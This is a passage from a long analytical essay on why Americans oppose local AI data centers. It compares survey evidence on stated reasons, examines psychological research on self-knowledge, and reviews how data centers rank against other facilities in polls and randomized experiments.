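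Even a national halt might not slow AI by much. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* points out that existing data centers would keep running and that companies would spend their money on better research or on power supplies for later construction. It estimates that a one-year freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only months. This estimate is a guess and may be too low, because researchers also need computing power to test new methods.

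### Delay and cost

But moving a data center takes time, and delay is expensive. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. A company that goes abroad may therefore wait longer, although Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. In the financial model behind Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a site's returns depend more on how quickly it comes online than on energy costs or tax incentives.

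Companies are vulnerable to delay because they have committed so much money. Axios cites a Financial Times finding that six of the largest had nearly $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments and roughly $1.5 trillion in lease obligations. Waging Nonviolence (2026), a publication for activists, argues that companies are taking these financial risks years before AI is profitable, so just slowing AI down could put some of them out of business.

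There is some evidence of such costs. Oracle has acted to protect itself from the cost of delays to Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico. Davis and Olson attribute those delays to local opposition, but also to permits and power supply. Helen Kou of the energy research firm BloombergNEF says in Latitude Media's *Are creative power deals actually speeding up development* that delays across the industry are canceling out efforts to get sites running sooner.

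A long enough delay would matter a great deal because AI data centers are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capacity of the largest one has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If opponents delayed all the largest sites by ten months, the largest data center on any given date would have half the capacity it would otherwise have. Opponents have not caused delays on that scale, and a company building at several sites can finish another one first.

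Opposition abroad could make it harder to move data centers there. In *No data centers in anyone's backyard*, Ramachandran and Sabhikhi want American activists to oppose data centers elsewhere too and to develop a joint strategy with people there. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) describes a Dutch case that shows what such opposition might look like. The town council of Zeewolde approved a Meta data center in December 2021. Within months the national government imposed a moratorium on new hyperscale sites, and local voters gave an anti-data center party a majority on the council. The Dutch Senate then blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up by July 2022, and the country later restricted sites above 70 megawatts to two locations. Building in the Netherlands became harder, but this doesn't show that Meta built less overall.

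There is decent evidence that opposition delays companies and costs them money, but very little so far that it has slowed the advance of AI. Taylor and Levin's strategy may need only the delays and expense, because a company might accept rules to end a costly delay even if the delay would never have slowed its AI development.

It is less clear whether the pressure would produce good rules. Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure’s Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance* argues that even failed moratorium bills help opponents, because they make it legitimate to demand that growth be slower or cost companies more. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* instead predicts a backlash in which critics dismiss later limits on AI computing as left-wing environmentalism disguised as safety. It argues that a treaty banning the development of superintelligence, enforced by international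 monitoring of data centers, would be better. It concedes that a pause of six to twelve months could help by leaving the most important decisions to a more competent administration.

### Whether data centers are a distraction

Schneier and Sanders worry that opponents could win many of these fights and still miss what the two see as the larger problem, the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies. They sympathize with the opposition and consider its complaints about land, energy prices and pollution legitimate. They also say the opposition seems fiercest in lower-income communities, though Jones found no meaningful difference by income in Gallup's survey.

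They suggest that for some people, opposing a data center may feel like the only concrete way to register concern or anger about AI. This motive is connected to AI, but it isn't quite the one in the off-switch claim. Someone could speak against a data center because they want to be counted, even if they expect it to open anyway, just as people sometimes vote for a candidate who is certain to lose.

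Schneier and Sanders suspect that the debate over data centers suits the companies, which would rather argue about how fast they build than about how their products should be used in schools, medicine or law. The market for business software is about twice the size of this year's spending on data centers, and the companies hope to capture the value of entire industries. Keeping a data center out of a town does not stop them from doing that. Demand for giant data centers may also fade as models shrink and people run them on their own phones and computers. If it does, residents will lose the leverage that Garimella describes.

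They want opponents to start with data centers and go on to demand state regulation of AI, taxes on AI computing, publicly controlled AI systems and limits on corporate money in politics. After the November elections, Huq (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local*.

Taylor and Levin also want regulation and less corporate power, so they disagree with Schneier and Sanders mainly about whether local fights help the larger campaign. Schneier and Sanders think a focus on data centers draws attention away from it, while Taylor and Levin think local fights prepare people for it. Neither pair offers much evidence. Knowing what people did after they stopped a data center in 2025 would help. If most of them stopped campaigning once the developer left, Schneier and Sanders would be right to worry, and it would also seem unlikely that those people's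 goal had been to slow AI.

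## The reasons opponents give in surveys

Pollsters can ask Americans why they oppose data centers. Most opponents never organize a campaign or speak at a hearing, so columnists and organizers largely have to guess at their reasons.

In April 2026, a month after the telephone survey that found 71% opposed, Gallup sent a web survey to members of the Gallup Panel, a standing group of survey respondents. It asked them to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a data center in their area, then sorted the answers into categories. The Verge Today's *Ai data centers gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026) gives the sample as 2,054 adults.

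Jones described the main results. Gallup's published tables cover only the March survey, so several of the percentages below come from news reports of the April results in The Washington Times (2026) and *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Zeale and Draeger, 2026).

| What opponents mentioned | % of opponents |
|---|---|
| Use of resources (water 18, energy 18, broader environmental impacts 14) | 50 |
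| Quality of life | 22 |
| Utility bills and the cost of living | 20 |
| Pollution, including noise | 16 |
| Economic impacts | 14 |
| Negative views of AI | 14 |
| Specific concerns about AI, such as misuse or privacy | 13 |
| Jobs, or AI replacing workers | 12 |

The last row is probably part of "economic impacts". Even without it, the percentages add up to 149, so many people must have given more than one reason. Gallup's figures show how many people mentioned each reason, not how many put it first. Several news reports missed this. The Verge Today wrote that resource use was the "top concern" of half the opponents, Government Technology called it their "biggest concern", and Draeger described negative views of AI as the top concern of 14%.

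Judging by the reasons opponents state, most of the opposition is not about AI, but not all of it is clearly local either. According to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), the resources category includes farmland and deforestation as well as water and energy. Someone who wrote "energy" may have been thinking of the local grid or of the climate. Only the concern about the grid fits the local-harms reading, because someone worried about the climate would presumably object to a data center anywhere.

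### How many opponents mentioned AI

In Gallup's survey, 14% of opponents expressed a negative view of AI and 13% raised a specific concern about it, but Masley points out that Gallup did not say how many did both. If everyone with a specific concern also expressed a negative view, 14% of opponents mentioned AI. If nobody did both, 27% mentioned it. If the two kinds of answer were unrelated, about 2% would have given both, and the total would be about 25%.

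Since 71% of adults were opposed in March, 14% to 27% of opponents is about 10% to 19% of all adults. This is approximate because the 14% and 27% come from a different sample, the April panel, where opposition may not have been exactly 71%.

Masley's range leaves out the 12% of opponents who mentioned jobs or AI replacing workers. If all of them were talking about AI, and none were also counted in the other two categories, then 39% of opponents, or about 28% of all adults, mentioned AI.

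That also helps explain Zac Hill's much higher limit of 41%. The passage quoted in *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* doesn't show how he calculated it, but he probably added the 14% with negative views of AI, the 13% with specific concerns and the 14% who mentioned economic impacts, since these add up to 41%. The true figure could be that high only if no one's answers fell into more than one of these categories and every economic answer was about AI.

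Masley and Hill disagree mainly about whether fear of losing work is a concern about AI or about the economy. This is hard to settle because Gallup puts jobs and AI replacing workers in one category. Dale, who fears that AI will put his daughter out of work, would fall into it, but so might a neighbor who complains that the data center will employ only thirty people. One way to separate them is to ask whether each would have the same complaint if the building were used for something else. The neighbor could make the same complaint about a building that stored bank records, but Dale couldn't, so his fear is about AI as well as the economy.

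Answers about water can also be ambiguous. Suppose Ruth had written that the data center "would waste our water". Gallup would have counted her answer under resources, where Zeale lists "wasting resources" among the answers. But Ruth doesn't think the cannery wastes water, although it uses just as much, so when she calls the data center's use a waste, she is partly judging what the water is for. Hill's 41% is therefore an upper limit on the share of people who mentioned AI, but the share whose opposition depends on AI could be higher.

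### Asking for one reason

Masley cites a July Fox News poll as evidence that AI is not the main cause of the opposition, but the poll asked voters only for their "primary reason". He acknowledges that AI could matter to people without being their first concern. A question that accepts only one answer can miss a very common motive. If every opponent cared most about some local harm and second most about AI, the poll would show nobody opposing data centers because of AI.

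The previous month's Fox survey of 1,002 registered voters gives some reason to suspect that this happens. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 32% of voters favored a data center in their area, compared with 54% of those who used AI at least weekly and 68% of those who described AI as innovative. Opinions of AI and of data centers are clearly related, even if opponents rarely mention the connection. Similarly, only 1% of voters mentioned preventing data centers when they described their feelings about AI.

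Those gaps don't prove that liking AI makes people accept data centers. People who use AI every week may be more comfortable with technology companies, or more likely to think new industries bring money. The group who called AI innovative was also small, about 14% of the sample.

In a more recent poll, which OpenAI paid for, the polling firm TrueDot asked 1,952 registered voters in late October what worried them about data centers. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) reports that 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. More voters chose AI harms than water use, unlike in the Gallup answers, where water was ahead of each AI category. Still, bills, the grid and water together come to 51%, more than three times the figure for AI.

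OpenAI would presumably prefer a finding that people worry about their power bills to one that they fear its product. If its sponsorship affected the result, it probably made the share citing AI too low. But TrueDot's figures cover voters in general, including some who may support data centers while worrying about bills, so they don't measure opponents' reasons specifically.

### Blank boxes and lists

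After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most in their choice, to measure how much a list changes people's answers. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% picked the economy. Among other voters, who had to think of an answer themselves, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that wasn't on the list.

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute surveyed more than 3,200 adults in June. Its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reports that when opponents wrote in their own words, they most often used "water", "resources" and "environment". The institute also asked how much each of five factors had influenced people's judgment: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and "AI development". Close to 80% of opponents said all five had influenced them.

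AI was not among the opponents' most common words, yet about four in five of them said it had influenced them. This may be partly because the institute had asked about a data center "to support artificial intelligence", so opponents had little need to mention AI again when explaining their opposition.

The 80% is probably too high, however, because people exaggerate when asked how much something influenced them. TrueDot showed this by randomly splitting its October sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked the follow-up question only if they said yes. In that half, Lundry reports, just 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. The institute's question, like the one TrueDot asked the first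 half, assumed some influence and asked people to rate it.

Supporters in the institute's survey were also about as likely as opponents to say that all five factors mattered. If nearly everyone on both sides says so, the answers can't show why they disagree.

Lists of worries have the same weakness. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey of 2,202 registered voters for an advocacy group, 77% were very or somewhat concerned about higher electricity bills, with the same share for deals made without public input and for subsidies of unknown cost. The shares were 75% for insufficient public input, 74% for heavy water use and 73% for industrial noise. The four-point range gives little indication of which concern matters most. None of the six items was about AI itself, so someone who mainly feared AI could only report worry about other things, such as bills or noise.

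Concern about AI appears much more common when a survey lists it as a possible answer. The share who selected job losses from AI or automation in Verasight's May survey was almost four times the share of Gallup's opponents who raised jobs without prompting. Verasight's respondents also included supporters, but this should, if anything, make its figure lower.

### The distrust in Third Way's focus group

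Opponents may leave out a reason because it is an attitude toward the people involved rather than a fact about the project. The think tank Third Way held an online focus group of 100 swing voters on June 2, and Sagatelova and Becker (2026) concluded in *What's in It for Me* that the opposition has less to do with AI than with "anger and distrust of large corporations and government".

Their participants complained about pollution, traffic, noise and energy costs, as Gallup's did. But most were open to new data centers if they believed their communities would get the promised benefits, which they didn't. One said that companies get massive tax breaks and then fail to deliver the jobs. The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted in *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, also found that people answered "I don't believe them" whether she mentioned cooling systems that recycle water, millions in taxes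 or a thousand new jobs.

This is decent evidence that distrust makes other worries harder to relieve, but weaker evidence that distrust matters more than AI, partly because at least some participants were agreeing with an argument about AI. In one video the researchers showed the group, the investor Kevin O'Leary defended his planned AI data center in Utah to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. O'Leary promised 2,000 long-term jobs, and Carlson asked whether those justified the impact of AI on other American workers. Participants overwhelmingly sided with Carlson, including liberals who said they rarely agreed with him.

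The group also watched OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testify to Congress about the benefits of AI and data centers. Most found him unpersuasive, and one participant said he was "selling his own medicine". A discussion built around an investor and a chief executive will naturally turn to whether such people can be trusted. Participants might have said more about water if the researchers had shown them a county engineer explaining the water supply. Sagatelova and Becker say the findings, which they call "directional", cannot be extended to the whole population.

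### How well people know their own reasons

All these methods assume that opponents know why they are opposed. Psychologists have doubted this kind of self-knowledge since at least 1977, when Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None gave position as a reason, and when an interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

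In another study, people watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room. Many said the noise had made them rate the film lower, but their ratings were no lower than those of people who watched it in quiet.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people usually explain their own judgments by choosing a cause that sounds plausible, as a stranger would, rather than by observing the actual cause. In several experiments, outsiders who had only heard the situation described gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

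This could happen with data centers. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that most Americans feel they don't know a lot about data centers. Someone who vaguely dislikes them and has read for three years that they drain aquifers can give that as the reason when a pollster asks. It may be the real reason, but the person might have given it even if it weren't.

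Nisbett and Wilson's work is a reason to trust all stated reasons less, including the ones that mention AI, so it doesn't favor the anti-AI reading. Newspapers have spent years reporting that AI will take people's jobs, so an opponent who really cares about noise could just as easily blame AI.

Their critics thought they had gone too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of the experiments gave people an almost impossible task, because the researchers could see an effect by comparing two groups, but each participant had been in only one. Smith and Miller expected people to do better when a task was new and interesting to them. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report thoughts they are attending to at the time, and that errors arise mainly when researchers later ask them for a general explanation.

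In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stockings study. Shoppers may have looked along the row from left to right and switched to each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. They would often have ended up with the pair on the right, but they would have chosen it for its apparent quality, so they would have been right to deny that they chose it for its position.

These objections suggest trusting some opponents' explanations more than others'. Someone who has spent six months reading permit applications has thought about her reasons and can probably report many of them. Someone who first considers data centers when Gallup's survey arrives is more like the shopper with the stockings, and may not know why she objects. But the person who read the applications may also be an activist who knows which reasons a zoning board will accept, so she may report her motives less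 candidly even if she understands them better.

More recent experiments show how easily people can defend an opinion they don't hold. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people in Sweden a questionnaire on moral issues, used a trick page to reverse the meaning of two of the statements, and asked people to explain their answers. Some 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it. People who can give sincere reasons for the opposite of what they said a few minutes earlier can presumably also explain a real opinion with reasons that played no part in forming it. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens when the questionnaire hasn't been altered.

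*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* includes an exchange in which Erik Telford, a commentator, posted online that concerns about data centers' water use were false. He reported that many people answered, "I don't use AI and I don't want it." Telford doesn't say that these people had ever complained about water, and those who did care about it may not have replied, so the exchange is weak evidence that complaints about water are really about AI.

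### Taking people at their word

Masley thinks commentators should take what voters say seriously, which he calls more respectful and more democratic than trying to work out their secret beliefs. He considers it better to tell voters openly that he thinks they are wrong about water than to imagine that they secretly share his fear of AI.

As advice on how to argue with people, this is sound. A resident who asks about her well deserves an answer to that question. It also sensibly requires anyone who thinks opponents have a hidden motive to have evidence for it beyond the intensity of the backlash.

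But people can be honest about their reasons without knowing what caused their opinion, and it isn't disrespectful to investigate the cause. Masley does this himself when he attributes the backlash mostly to years of news coverage. Opponents answering Gallup's question would be more likely to write that data centers use too much water, and the coverage is his explanation for why they believe that. Someone who thinks dislike of AI made them more willing to believe the news stories is offering the same kind of explanation.

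Taking people at their word also means believing the minority who mention AI. If they were 25% of opponents, they would be about 18% of American adults, or more than 45 million people. And it means giving some weight to what people say when a pollster offers them a list of reasons, even if they exaggerate.

Ruth would be right to resent a columnist who told her she didn't really care about the aquifer, but she might not mind being asked whether she would give up the same water for a hospital, or for a chatbot she found useful. Pollsters rarely ask opponents questions like these. Her answers could be mistaken too, but we would learn more from them about the part AI plays in her opposition than from asking her again why she is opposed.

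## How data centers compare with other unwanted buildings

Ruth would accept a cannery that used as much water as the data center she opposes, so water can't be her whole reason. Pollsters can look for similar evidence nationally by asking people which other buildings they would accept nearby.

The competing explanations predict different results. If people object to big buildings in general, warehouses and factories should be about as unpopular as data centers. If they object to tech companies, those companies' other buildings should be unpopular too. If they object to AI, a data center that trains AI models should be less popular than one that runs a bank's website.

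Someone may prefer a warehouse to a data center because it contains no AI, uses less electricity or employs more people. The National Security Institute randomized its comparison of data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, but most pollsters have asked about several buildings and reported the answers side by side.

### Power plants

In Gallup's March survey, 53% of adults opposed a nuclear plant in their area, compared with 71% who opposed an AI data center. Strong opposition was 34% for a nuclear plant and 48% for a data center. Jones notes that opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. But Gallup has asked only six times, and not once between 2007 and 2026, so it would have missed any rise after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

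Most of the 18-point gap comes from men. Among men, 38% opposed the nuclear plant and 68% the data center. Among women, the figures were 67% and 76%. Men and women differed much more over the nuclear plant than over the data center, so the comparison depends a good deal on what people think of nuclear plants. It depends much less on party, as the gap was 18 to 20 points among Republicans, independents and Democrats.

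A Heatmap poll found a wider gap. Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap from August 8 to 13, with a margin of error of 2.3 points, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). *Shocking statistic* (Mark, 2026) reports that 44% supported a nearby nuclear plant and 15% supported a nearby data center. Data centers were also less popular than wind farms, battery storage, gas plants and even coal plants. Washington Examiner's *The data center panic is winning while China cheers* (2026) argues that only someone "hopelessly misinformed" could prefer living near a coal plant to living near a data center.

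Coal, gas, nuclear and wind plants produce electricity, and batteries store it, but data centers use it. Someone worried about power bills could therefore prefer a coal plant to a data center without believing that the plant's smoke is harmless. That would fit the view that people oppose data centers because of local harms.

People may also trust the builders of power plants more than they trust tech companies. When Blue Rose Research asked people whom they trusted more to protect communities from the harms of data centers, they picked electric utilities 48% of the time, oil and gas companies 49% and big tech companies 26%. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show whether data centers rank low because of concern about bills, distrust of tech companies or dislike of AI.

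Heatmap also compares data centers with fracking, which expanded quickly across the country in the 2010s. It concludes that fracking was never this unpopular, since opposition peaked at 60% in a Pew poll in spring 2020, while 75% of voters now oppose a local data center. But Pew asked about expanding fracking in general, not about a well near the respondent's home. A closer comparison is national opposition to data centers, which Change Research put at roughly 53% in April 2026, lower than fracking's peak.

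### Warehouses, factories and houses

Power plants are a demanding comparison because many people fear them. The Salata Institute's November 2025 survey of 1,000 adults included more ordinary buildings. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), a large e-commerce warehouse scored .61, a car factory .57, a data center .51 and a petrochemical plant .37. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* reports that about 40% of the survey's respondents supported a local data center and 32% opposed it, while 23% supported a petrochemical plant and 52% opposed it.

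These results fit Stephen Ansolabehere's conclusion that people judge data centers like other big industrial projects. Among respondents, 66% thought a data center would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution. But nearly two-thirds thought it would create long-term jobs, and about as many expected economic growth.

Ansolabehere then tested which of these beliefs best predicted support. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. But when he controlled for their beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, that relationship weakened by about half. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, according to the Salata Institute, though Axios reports it was twice as important as electricity prices.

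Either figure suggests power bills are not the main concern. But "quality of life" is so broad that it may partly restate the opinion it is supposed to explain. Someone who expects noise and traffic will say a data center would make life in the area worse, and so might someone who just doesn't want AI next door.

By the following August, support for data centers had fallen well below support for other buildings. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,007 adults online for ITIF from August 8 to 12, asking whether they would support ten kinds of development in their community. Net support is the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed.

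| Development | Net support | In favor (%) | Opposed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New housing | +43 | 58 | 15 |
| Road or highway | +30 | 48 | 18 |
| Solar farm | +25 | 47 | 22 |
| Warehouse | +21 | 44 | 23 |
| Wind farm | +21 | 43 | 22 |
| Train station | +18 | 43 | 25 |
| Shopping mall | +16 | 42 | 26 |
| Office complex | +10 | 35 | 25 |
| Power plant or electric infrastructure | +2 | 35 | 33 |
| Data center | −20 | 26 | 46 |

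A warehouse can be as big and plain as a data center, and it brings more trucks, yet warehouses had 41 points more net support in the poll. This is strong evidence against the idea that Americans simply dislike large construction. The poll also counts against Robert Bryce's comparison between opponents of data centers and the rural residents who fight wind and solar farms, because wind and solar farms are about as popular nationally as warehouses. Bryce may still be right about the people who live beside a proposed project, who are too few to show up in a national sample.

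ITIF also asked about nearby land that had no other viable use, and 49% would rather leave it empty, while 33% would rather have a data center on it. Among people planning to vote Republican, 44% preferred the empty land, compared with 56% of those planning to vote Democratic. The people who preferred empty land must have thought a data center would be worse than nothing, since a park or a better employer wasn't a possibility.

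The percentages in this poll aren't comparable with Heatmap's. In the same week, ITIF found 46% opposed to a local data center and Heatmap found 75%. The main reason for the gap is probably that more than a quarter of ITIF's respondents took neither side, while only about a tenth of Heatmap's did. A building's rank within one poll is therefore more informative than its percentage.

Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, thinks developers are facing an argument about "how fast to move on AI" rather than ordinary resistance to a large building. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) provides his best evidence. People who think AI is bad for society are more pessimistic than everyone else about building in general, but the gap is far wider for data centers.

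Opinions of AI seem to be connected with opinions of data centers in particular. If these people were only gloomy about new construction, the gap should be about the same for every building, and it isn't. It's unclear which opinion causes the other, since someone who thinks a data center has raised her power bill could come to think worse of AI.

### Why transmission lines matter

Mowshowitz observes that transmission lines poll about as badly as coal plants, which complicates both the anti-AI and the local-harms readings. Transmission lines have no obvious connection to AI, use no water and give off no exhaust. This suggests that people can strongly oppose infrastructure without either AI or severe pollution as a reason.

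General distrust could explain opposition to both transmission lines and data centers. In both cases, a large company builds the project with officials' approval, people somewhere else get most of the benefit, and few permanent jobs remain after construction. Residents who assume that such deals are made at their expense would object to both, and they might use whichever complaint suited the project. ITIF's results offer some support, because "power plant or electric infrastructure" came second to last. But that category combines transmission lines with power plants, so it doesn't show how lines alone would rank.

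Distrust could explain the rest of ITIF's list only if it were selective. Large contractors also build highways with officials' approval, but highways are popular, perhaps because residents can drive on them. Solar and wind farms are harder to explain, because far more people support them than oppose them even though they too have few permanent workers and send much of their power elsewhere.

People also have real local reasons to oppose transmission lines, which can cross farms, spoil views and make homeowners fear for their property values. By 2026, some lines were also linked to AI. NationofChange cites an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that found 130 transmission projects approved in 2024 solely to connect private data centers in seven eastern and midwestern states. Some people who oppose a new line may therefore be opposing the data center at the end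 of it. If lines were just as unpopular before the AI boom, that would be better evidence of general distrust.

### The companies and their other buildings

An e-commerce warehouse scored highest of the four facilities the Salata Institute compared, which supports Masley's point that Amazon's warehouses are popular. Few Americans strongly disapprove of the companies that build the biggest AI data centers. Masley's figures are 5% for Google, 7% for Microsoft, 8% for Amazon and 22% for Meta. Even if everyone who strongly disapproved of Meta also opposed data centers, they would make up less than a third of the opponents in Heatmap's August poll.

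Companies known mainly for AI are less popular. Blue Rose Research asked 4,655 people about seven companies on December 19 and 20, 2025. Because of rounding, its net figures sometimes differ by a point from those calculated from the other columns.

| Company | Favorable (%) | Unfavorable (%) | Haven't heard enough (%) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 78 | 19 | 3 | +58 |
| Amazon | 76 | 21 | 3 | +56 |
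| Facebook | 62 | 35 | 3 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 13 | 79 | −5 |
| OpenAI | 29 | 36 | 35 | −7 |
| Twitter/X | 32 | 48 | 19 | −16 |
| xAI | 11 | 33 | 56 | −22 |

Blue Rose concludes that Americans are not against tech but have concerns about AI companies specifically. That fits the anti-AI reading, but the evidence is weak. Nearly four in five people didn't know enough about Anthropic to have an opinion. Elon Musk's reputation may explain much of the result for xAI, since X, his social network, was also unpopular. That leaves OpenAI, which slightly more people disliked than liked. Google is popular even though it also develops leading AI models, which suggests that working on AI doesn't ruin a company's reputation if people already use its maps and email.

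Liking a company also doesn't mean trusting it. In the same research, only 27% trusted tech companies a lot or somewhat to do the right thing in developing AI.

Masley also mentions that 11% more people opposed a computer chip factory than a traditional factory, and he wonders whether the extra opponents dislike AI or big tech. But many more people were also unsure about the chip factory, which suggests that they didn't know what it would be like. Unfamiliarity could also be increasing opposition to data centers.

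### AI data centers and ordinary ones

The most direct comparison is between data centers with different purposes. ITIF's poll asked whether people would support building more of several things in America. Net support was +18 for data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage (42% in favor, 24% opposed), +11 for those for government data, and −2 for those for training AI models (31% in favor, 33% opposed). ITIF's summary describes the 42% as a majority, but it is a plurality.

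Naming AI training instead of banking lowered net support by 20 points. Heatmap found a similar pattern when Embold surveyed more than 2,500 people in early October. Respondents were much more likely to favor data centers that run streaming, online banking and GPS than ones involved in AI, according to *The No. 1 Reason Americans Would Support a Data Center* (2026).

This seems to conflict with Change Research's finding that local opposition was the same whether or not the description of the data center mentioned AI. But people who hear only that a building stores information may still think of chatbots, whereas mentioning online banking gives them another use to think of.

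Two surveys from late 2025 hint that the "AI" label once made a larger difference. In the Salata Institute's November survey, 32% of adults opposed a local "data center". A month later, over 60% of the 2,000 registered voters in a Caltech survey opposed local "AI data centers". YouGov conducted both surveys, and about a quarter of respondents in each took no side. But they sampled different populations, and the Salata Institute's respondents were comparing the data center with a petrochemical plant, which may have made it look better. If the difference was real, it may have vanished by April because people had learned to associate all data centers with AI.

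A flattering description can raise support too. Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters in May that data centers power the high-speed internet used for remote work, education, telehealth and smartphones. Of those voters, 16% strongly favored one in their community, more than twice the 7% in Gallup's survey. The description left out AI but also listed things people value, so the difference can't be attributed to AI alone.

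The gap in ITIF's poll has the same weakness. Most people bank online, but few have any use for training an AI model. Respondents might have been more willing to accept a data center that ran AI tools for reading hospital scans. Support was lower for storing government data than for banking, which shows that purpose can matter even when AI isn't involved.

The gap could also reflect fear of a bigger building, as Masley suggests, since AI data centers are often far larger than traditional ones. This would explain the gap without any dislike of AI, but only if people know about the size difference, and many probably don't. In Blue Rose Research's polling, 23% had heard nothing at all about new data centers being built in the United States, and another 29% had heard only a little. Still, people may have a vague impression that AI uses enormous amounts of energy, which would be enough to make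 them prefer the bank's data center.

Replacing banking with AI training lowered net support by 26 points among people planning to vote Democratic and by 13 among Republican voters. Democrats may dislike AI more, but the difference could also reflect their greater concern about the environment. In Gallup's survey, 56% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers. If respondents believed that AI sites are larger, that would have put off more Democrats even if both parties had the same opinion of AI.

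When ITIF asked about office space for an American tech company's new AI laboratory, net support was only +5, lower than for data centers for banking or for government data. Concern about size or water can't easily explain this result, because the building is an office. Part of the result reflects weak support for offices in general, since an ordinary office complex had only +10 when people were asked about their own community. The question also mentioned a tech company, so dislike of tech could have lowered support. Even so, this is some of the best evidence in these polls that AI can make a building less popular without making it worse to live near.

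AI's effect is still too small to explain all of the opposition. Net support was −20 for a data center in the respondent's own community with no purpose given, 18 points lower than for AI training centers somewhere in America. If people assumed the local data center was for AI, putting it in their community reduced support about as much as changing its purpose from banking to AI. If they assumed it was an ordinary data center, its location mattered even more.

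How a data center gets its power may also matter more than what it does. Blue Rose Research asked people about an AI data center near their community. If it ran mainly on wind or solar power, 53% would support it and 28% would oppose it. If it ran mainly on coal or gas, 31% would support it and 47% would oppose it. Net support differed by 41 points, even though the data center was for AI in both cases. That difference is twice the gap between banking and AI training in ITIF's poll.

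Blue Rose published these results in March, before opposition reached its summer level, and some respondents may have been approving of clean energy more than of the data center. But if AI had been most people's main objection, wind or solar power probably would not have led more than half of them to accept an AI data center near their community.

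## What randomized survey experiments show

People who dislike AI are more likely to oppose data centers, but they may also differ from other people in age, politics or trust in large companies. A pollster can get around this problem by choosing at random what each respondent is told. For example, a pollster could tell 1,000 people that a proposed building will train AI models and another 1,000 that it will process bank payments. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should be nearly alike in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure. If the group told about AI is ten points more opposed, the description caused the difference.

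Random assignment doesn't show which part of a description changed people's answers, so the pollster would also have to give both groups the same building size. If 60% oppose the bank's building and 70% oppose the AI one, mentioning AI accounts for ten points, but the experiment doesn't explain the 60 points of opposition that both groups share.

### The University of Virginia's four facilities

*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment that the University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran to find out whether the opposition is ordinary NIMBYism. The institute randomly assigned each person in a politically representative sample of 809 American adults to consider a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant, a landfill or a data center. It asked how they would feel about having that facility within 10 miles of their home, and had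 them write down the thoughts that came to mind.

Respondents also rated how much the facility would benefit themselves, their neighborhood, their town or city, their state and the country. They then rated how opportunistic they expected its builder to be, meaning whether it would break promises, alter facts or hurt the community to get ahead.

No respondent saw more than one facility, so seeing a landfill first couldn't make a data center look better. Warehouses were the most popular and landfills the least, and nuclear plants were more popular than data centers. Gallup had also found more opposition to data centers than to nuclear plants, but it asked the same people about both.

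If the institute divided the sample evenly, each group had about 200 people, which makes the margin of error on a difference between two percentages nearly ten points. The experiment could detect a gap as wide as Gallup's 18 points, but it could easily miss a gap of five.

The institute concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but use a data center proposal to judge the AI industry. The researcher Maura Austin describes people as "channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner, 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

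This conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from the results. The institute varied the type of facility, but it didn't ask one group about a data center with AI and another about the same data center without it. Cole argues that the comparison can still isolate what drives opposition, because the facilities share some features but not others. For example, warehouses and data centers both bring big tech to mind, but they differ in the resources they use and the permanent jobs they provide.

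However, four facilities allow only three independent comparisons, and these four differ in many more than three ways. A data center differs from a warehouse in jobs, electricity use, water use, noise, truck traffic, familiarity and connection to AI. Random assignment shows that the type of facility changed people's answers, but not which of these features was responsible.

The landfill is a useful check on the institute's conclusion because it was the least popular of the four facilities, although it has nothing to do with AI. Americans can evidently dislike a facility more than a data center just because of what it would be like to have nearby. They could dislike data centers, which ranked between the nuclear plant and the landfill, for the same kind of reason.

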